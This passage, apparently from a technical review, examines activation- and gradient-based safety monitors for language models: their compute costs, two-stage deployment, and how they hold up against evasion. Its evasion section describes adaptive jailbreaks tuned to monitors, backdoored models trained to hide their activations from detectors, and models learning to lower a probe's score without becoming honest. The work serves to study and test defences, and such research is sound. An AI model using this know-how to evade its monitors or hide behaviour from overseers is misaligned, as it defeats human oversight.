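In the earlier example, d = (0.5, −0.5) and h = (1, 2). If P = (1, −1) and Q = (1, 1), then P d is 1, Q h is 3, and the compressed gradient is their product, 3. Building the four-entry gradient and then projecting it gives the same answer. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, projecting each factor to 64 numbers takes about 1 million operations per token instead of 34 million, and the result has 4,096 entries instead of 17 million. The software can add the results for different tokens together and keep a separate small table for each request in a batch. It still has to carry the error back through the layers, so the total falls from about 48 billion operations per token to a little over 32 billion.

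If the monitor uses only the size of the gradient, the formula that sums over pairs of tokens also avoids building the table. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the prompt's length. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table, the formula takes fewer operations than building the gradient only for prompts of up to about 2,000 tokens, or 4,000 if the software counts each pair once.

A monitor that compares every prompt with one fixed reference gradient might not need a backward pass. Shifting the weights slightly in the direction of the reference changes the loss on a prompt by about the size of the shift times the dot product of the prompt's gradient and the reference. An operator could keep a second, slightly shifted copy of the model and compare the two copies' losses on "Sure". This would take two forward passes, which ordinary serving software could run. It would not reproduce GradSafe, which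 averages cosine similarities over many slices, and rounding errors could be larger than the difference in loss. The method would need testing before anyone relied on it.

### Labels and retraining

Probes need little compute to run, but they take work to set up. McKenzie and colleagues needed about three hours to generate their synthetic training data, with up to 100 simultaneous requests to GPT-4o, and a few minutes to label each test set. Training a probe on saved activations took up to two hours on an A100. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model as a monitor also took about two hours, though on a faster processor, so probes save compute almost entirely at run time.

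The whole project used about $7,000 of computing, including failed experiments. Storing its 414 gigabytes of datasets and saved activations cost less than $10 a month. Long prompts are much harder to handle. At a width of 4,096, one layer's activations for a million tokens take up about 8 gigabytes. Training on long prompts was so expensive for Kramár and colleagues because they could not fit the prompts into the processors' memory and had to keep moving data in and out.

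When a company replaces its model, the activations change. The company can reuse its labelled texts, but it has to run them through the new model, retrain the probe and set a new threshold. Gradient monitors are easier to update. GradSafe needs only four labelled prompts, so computing new reference gradients takes four backward passes. The influence test needs trusted examples but no examples of the fault. Both still need a new threshold, and setting a strict one takes thousands of harmless prompts.

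### Two stages for a million requests

Suppose a service gets a million requests a day and runs the influence test on all of them, at 26 seconds each on an H100. That is 26 million seconds of computation a day, enough to keep about 300 H100s running continuously. If a probe first selects 1% of the requests, the test runs on only 10,000 and needs about three H100s. At 1,000 tokens per request, running the probe on all million requests takes about 8 trillion operations, which one H100 could finish in seconds.

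The second stage can't catch bad requests that the first stage misses. Suppose 100 of the million requests are bad, and the first stage catches 43% of them, as the best high-stakes probe did at a false positive rate of 1%. The two stages together can then catch at most 43. Most activation detectors did little better than chance against the backdoor with a contextual trigger. In that case, a first stage that selected 1% of requests might send only one or two of the 100 bad ones to the second.

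A looser first stage misses less but needs more processors. At the 20% to 40% false positive rate that McKenzie and colleagues suggest, the number of processors would rise from 3 to between 60 and 120.

Using two stages reduces false alarms. With a threshold that flags 5% of normal requests, the influence test alone would raise about 50,000 false alarms a day. If a probe first selected 1% of requests for the test, there would be about 500, assuming the two monitors' mistakes are unrelated. The two stages would also catch 43 real cases, so about 8% of the alarms would be correct, compared with 0.2% for the test alone.

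These estimates use timings from large batches, but live requests arrive unevenly, so the service would need a queue or spare processors for busy hours. Each of the three processors would finish about three and a half batches of 939 requests a day, and each result would arrive almost seven hours after its batch started. At that speed, the influence test could help staff review suspicious conversations afterwards, but it could not stop a harmful answer from reaching the user.

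## How the monitors hold up against evasion

Most results so far come from prompts and backdoors that nobody designed to evade the monitor being tested. People who want harmful answers will try to avoid detection, so a monitor may do much worse in deployment than these results suggest. How much worse depends on what the adversary can see and change.

### Three adversaries

The first adversary is a user who can only write text. They can see the model's replies and often tell whether the service blocked one, but they have no access to weights, activations or scores. Most people who attack Gemini or Claude are in this position.

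The second adversary has full access to the model and the monitor, and can privately compute the monitor's score for any input. This case matters mainly when somebody else runs the same model and monitor as a service, because someone with a copy of an open model could run it without a monitor. Research has shown that adversaries with full access can evade activation monitors.

The third adversary shapes the model's training, for example by planting a backdoor and then releasing the model. This adversary can change both the input and how the model processes it. A developer can accidentally take on the same role by using a monitor's score as a training signal.

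### Why the test has to be adaptive

*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) calls an attack adaptive if the attacker used the output of the monitor, or a similar one, while preparing the attack. Most collections of jailbreaks are not adaptive in this sense, because the people who wrote the prompts were trying to get past a model's refusals and had no reason to avoid any particular monitor.

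Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the prompts in such a collection, and its mistakes are independent. An attacker who can test prompts on a private copy of the monitor has about a 95% chance, within 60 tries, of finding one that gets through. The company never sees the failed tries. If the attacker had to make them on the live service, the company could notice the alarms and close the account.

Even adaptive tests are better at revealing a monitor's weaknesses than at proving its strength, since a failed attack may only mean that the attackers didn't try hard enough.

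Anthropic advised adaptive testing before anyone trusted the results of its first probes. The GradSafe paper reports no adaptive test, so its detection rates are probably higher than the method would achieve against an informed attacker.

### Gradient Cuff against adapted attacks

Hu and colleagues tested their own monitor, Gradient Cuff, by adapting three kinds of jailbreak to it. They measured the share of prompts refused, including those the model refused on its own.

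| Model | Jailbreak | Original attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | PAIR | 0.770 | 0.778 |
| Llama-2 7B | TAP | 0.950 | 0.898 |
| Llama-2 7B | GCG | 0.988 | 0.986 |
| Vicuna 7B | PAIR | 0.694 | 0.356 |
| Vicuna 7B | TAP | 0.570 | 0.562 |
| Vicuna 7B | GCG | 0.892 | 0.880 |

The only large change was on Vicuna, where the refusal rate for PAIR fell by almost half, far more than chance would explain. The other changes are small enough to be noise, since Hu and colleagues started from only 100 harmful instructions.

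Hu and colleagues conclude that Gradient Cuff is robust to the adapted GCG attack and only mildly weakened by the other two. But PAIR and TAP are closely related, so it is odd that adapting PAIR worked so well on Vicuna while adapting TAP did nothing. The adapted TAP attack may have been poor. A real attacker can choose whichever method works best, so 0.356 is a better measure of Gradient Cuff's protection of Vicuna than the average is. On the adapted PAIR prompts, Gradient Cuff's rate was still almost twice that of SmoothLLM or the filter for improbable text.

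### Attacks on the Gemini and Claude monitors

In the Gemini study, the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash did equally well on short, plainly worded cyberattack requests. When a language model rewrote the requests as stories, the probe missed 42.46% of them, while Flash missed 20.65%. Kramár and colleagues checked automatically that the rewritten prompts still led to harmful answers.

The other results are mixed on whether probes are more fragile than language models. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 33.87% of the rewritten requests, and the smaller Flash Lite missed 41.76%, about as many as the selected probe. A variant of that probe that takes the highest score of any single token missed 22.97%. The design of the probe therefore mattered about as much as the choice between a probe and a language model. One probe missed 3.94%, but it also flagged 70% of the harmless conversations about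 security, so it would be useless in practice.

Kramár and colleagues call this set of prompts "adaptive red teaming", but the language model wrote each prompt in a single attempt, and every monitor faced the same prompts. The test therefore doesn't show how either monitor would do against prompts tuned to it. The team had first tried a more elaborate method that improved the prompts over several rounds, but found it no better. They also say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

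Anthropic's test of its production system was closer to a real attack. The company paid people to find a "universal" jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could keep revising their prompts against the system. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions and the answers were at least half as detailed as those of a model without safeguards.

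| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One classifier for whole exchanges | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Two language models in a cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Final system, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

Attackers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found one such vulnerability, but no strategy that worked on all eight questions. This is the most demanding published test of a monitor that uses activations. It tested the whole system, though, so it doesn't show how the probe would do without the language model behind it.

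It also doesn't show that adding the probe made the system more robust. If the final system were as vulnerable as the cascade of two language models, 198,000 attempts would turn up at most one vulnerability about 48% of the time. Even if it were as vulnerable as the oldest system in the table, the chance of that result would be about 12%. These estimates treat the attempts as independent and equally skilled. The tests also differed in other ways, including the protected models and, for some systems, the questions and payments.

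Paid volunteers may also miss jailbreaks that experts can find. Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade of two language models, but experts outside it found one using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Probes against text classifiers

A 2024 paper, *Activation Monitoring*, reported that simple probes withstood adversarial pressure better than text classifiers, whatever level of access the attacker had. It also found that the two kinds of monitor made uncorrelated errors, which supports using them together, since an attacker then needs a prompt that gets past both. However, the errors might be more correlated on prompts that an attacker has selected because they fool both monitors.

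Aremu and colleagues got a different result in 2026 when they measured how often four monitors missed harmful replies from Qwen2.5 7B. They set each monitor's threshold for a false positive rate of 1%. They generated the jailbreaks with AutoDAN, first in its ordinary form and then in a version adapted to each monitor.

| Monitor | What it reads | Missed, ordinary attack | Missed, adapted attack |
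|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 88% | 79% |
| Activation probe | Activations | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermark | Activations | 68% | 37% |

The probe did better than both text classifiers against the ordinary attack but worse than both against the adapted one. Its AUROC against the ordinary attack was 0.87, but it missed three-quarters of the harmful replies at the strict threshold.

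The comparison is not quite even, because the attackers practised on different stand-ins for the probe and the text classifiers. For the probe, they used another probe of the same kind. For both text classifiers, they used a smaller version of Qwen3Guard, which is a poor substitute for Llama Guard. This probably explains why the adapted attacks on the text classifiers did no better than the ordinary one. A real attacker could download either text classifier and practise on an exact copy.

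Which kind of monitor is safer may therefore depend on what the attacker can obtain. If the model is open, an attacker can train a similar probe on the same activations. The activations of Gemini and Claude are not public, so an outside attacker would have to practise on a different model or on the live service. If the company's text classifier is public, the probe could be harder to evade than the classifier. The 2024 and 2026 results could then both be right, but for different settings.

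### A monitor with a secret key

Aremu and colleagues designed the fourth monitor in the table. They fine-tuned the model so that its activations point along a secret, randomly chosen direction when it gives a harmful reply. The monitor measures the cosine similarity between the activations and that direction. An attacker who knows the whole method still doesn't know which direction to avoid.

Prompts that evaded a practice version of the watermark monitor with a different key evaded the real one 37% of the time. Aremu and colleagues describe this as less than half the evasion rate of any other monitor they tested. But the ordinary attack, which makes no attempt to avoid the monitor, succeeded 68% of the time, and an attacker who knows about the watermark could use that attack instead. A fairer comparison uses the worse result for each monitor, which is 68% for the watermark and between 88%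 and 93% for the others. The watermark is still an improvement by this measure, but a smaller one than the 37% figure suggests.

Practising against several keys at once did not help the attacker much. Of 1,000 candidate prompts, 16 evaded all four practice monitors, and six of those also evaded a fifth monitor whose key the attacker did not know.

The method also assumes that attackers never learn what the real monitor decided. That is realistic if a company only records alarms for later review. If the monitor blocks replies, as Anthropic's does, each block reveals its decision to the attacker, and Aremu and colleagues did not test this case. The fine-tuning also lowered scores by up to 2.2 percentage points on seven tests of the model's general abilities.

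### Are weight-based signals harder to evade?

Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest that their influence test can catch behaviour that adversaries have hidden from activation monitors. Their main evidence is a backdoored Gemma 2 2B that they trained to keep its activations looking normal to a Mahalanobis detector. The table compares AUROC on this model with AUROC on an ordinary version with the same trigger.

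| Detector | Ordinary backdoor | Hidden backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.943 | 0.660 |
| Mahalanobis distance with scaled activations | 0.953 | 0.853 |
| TED | 0.972 | 0.910 |
| Autoencoder | 0.956 | 0.365 |
| Influence test | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The hidden backdoor weakened all four activation detectors but had no effect on the influence test. The model with the hidden backdoor was also trained on four times as many examples as the other model, and a larger share of them contained the trigger, so it is hard to say how much of each detector's drop in performance comes from hiding the backdoor.

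The larger problem is that nobody trained the model to evade the influence test. The result shows that a model can learn to evade one signal without evading the other, so the two are at least partly independent, but it doesn't show that the influence test is hard to evade. TED, which reads activations, also held up fairly well. A text filter that searched for the backdoor's fixed reply would have held up too, yet an adversary could defeat it by choosing different words.

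A more fundamental argument offered for trusting the influence test is that a backdoor has to use flat directions in weight space, where changes hardly affect normal behaviour. If this is true, an adversary could hide from the test only by damaging the model's normal behaviour, which ordinary testing would reveal.

But the score depends on which weights affect the triggered reply, while the argument is about which weights training can change safely. Suppose a model has two weights, with curvatures of 100 and 1, and a trusted example has the gradient (10, 0). The formula behind the influence test predicts a correlation of zero between the losses on the trusted example and a triggered input if the triggered input has the gradient (0, 1), and 0.71 if it has the gradient (10, 1). The model could treat normal inputs identically in both cases, because the gradient (10, 1) only means that the triggered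 reply also depends on a weight that normal replies use.

An adversary who controls all of training also has some influence over which directions are flat, because the curvature is that of the finished model. The argument therefore describes where a backdoor tends to end up when nothing in training pushes it elsewhere. An adversary who knew which score the monitor used would have a reason to move the backdoor, and might not have to move it far. Lyons Keenan and colleagues' small test network only narrowly met their condition for detection, and they say that larger models may behave differently. The influence test takes a lot of computation, and so would training a model against it. That may deter some adversaries, but nobody appears to have tried such training.

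The reference examples are another weak point, since an adversary might be able to plant some of them. In a test on a classifier with a backdoor, the version of the score that compares each image with one class at a time fell from an AUROC of 0.997 to 0.878 when 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger. The basic score fell by less.

The little direct evidence on attackers who know about the monitor is discouraging. Such attackers made a simpler version of Dhaliwal and Shintre's gradient detector perform little better than guessing on photographs, and Zhong and Raghunathan do not consider their own weight-based monitor robust to such attackers. There is no good evidence yet that weight-based monitors are harder to evade than activation-based ones when attackers target them directly.

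### Several detectors at once

A defender can run several detectors if a model can learn to fool one without fooling the others. *Beyond Black-Box Obfuscation* (2025) tested this on models under pressure to evade activation detectors. In one test, a detector based on the main directions of variation caught only 17% to 30% of the harmful behaviour, while an autoencoder caught all of it on four of the five models. A combined detector that raised an alarm whenever any individual detector did was almost always right.

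The autoencoder was the best detector here and the worst in Lyons Keenan and colleagues' test. A defender therefore can't know in advance which detector will work best, which is a good reason to use several. But using several also adds false alarms. Three detectors that each flag 1% of normal inputs could together flag up to 3%, so each would need a stricter threshold to keep the total at 1%.

### Training a model against its own monitor

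A developer might use a probe to train a model as well as to monitor it. For example, if a probe can detect lying, training could reward answers that get a low score. But the model might learn to lower the score without becoming more honest, and the developer would lose a working monitor.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested this with toxic language and a small model, Gemma 3 1B. In their first method, the model wrote five replies to each prompt, and a probe picked the least and most toxic. They then trained the model to prefer the least toxic reply to the most toxic one. For comparison, they used a text classifier instead of the probe to pick the replies. Before training, 23% of the model's replies were toxic. The last two columns give the AUROC of probes that were not used in the training and of new probes trained afterwards.

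| Who chose the replies | Toxic replies after training | Unused probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The probe that chose the replies for training was still accurate afterwards, with an AUROC of 0.977. Surprisingly, probes lost more accuracy when the text classifier chose the replies. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing replies by probe score trains the model to keep the features that the probe reads. The text classifier also removed more of the toxic replies, and those that remained may have been harder to recognise. Training can make a probe less accurate even when the probe was not used in it, so developers need to retest their probes after every update to the model.

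Their second method added the probe's score directly to the training loss as a penalty while the model learned from toxic comments. The probe's AUROC was 0.942 afterwards, compared with 0.974 after the same training without the penalty. New probes reached 0.973. The penalty reduced toxicity only slightly, to 35% of replies from 38% without it.

These AUROCs may overstate how well a deployed monitor would hold up. Wehner and Fritz think training lowered the probe's scores on toxic and harmless replies alike, which leaves the ranking almost intact. A monitor that kept its old threshold would then miss many toxic replies it used to catch. Setting a new threshold would restore much of its accuracy.

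The experiment is small. Wehner and Fritz ran each version once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the difference between 11% and 15% is four replies. They also cite work in which training with lie detectors produced either honesty or evasion, depending on the setup.

They advise training new probes after changing the model. This is easy for toxic language, because a text classifier can label the new examples. It is much harder for deception, because the text may not show which answers are lies, and a developer would need another way to identify them before training the new probe.
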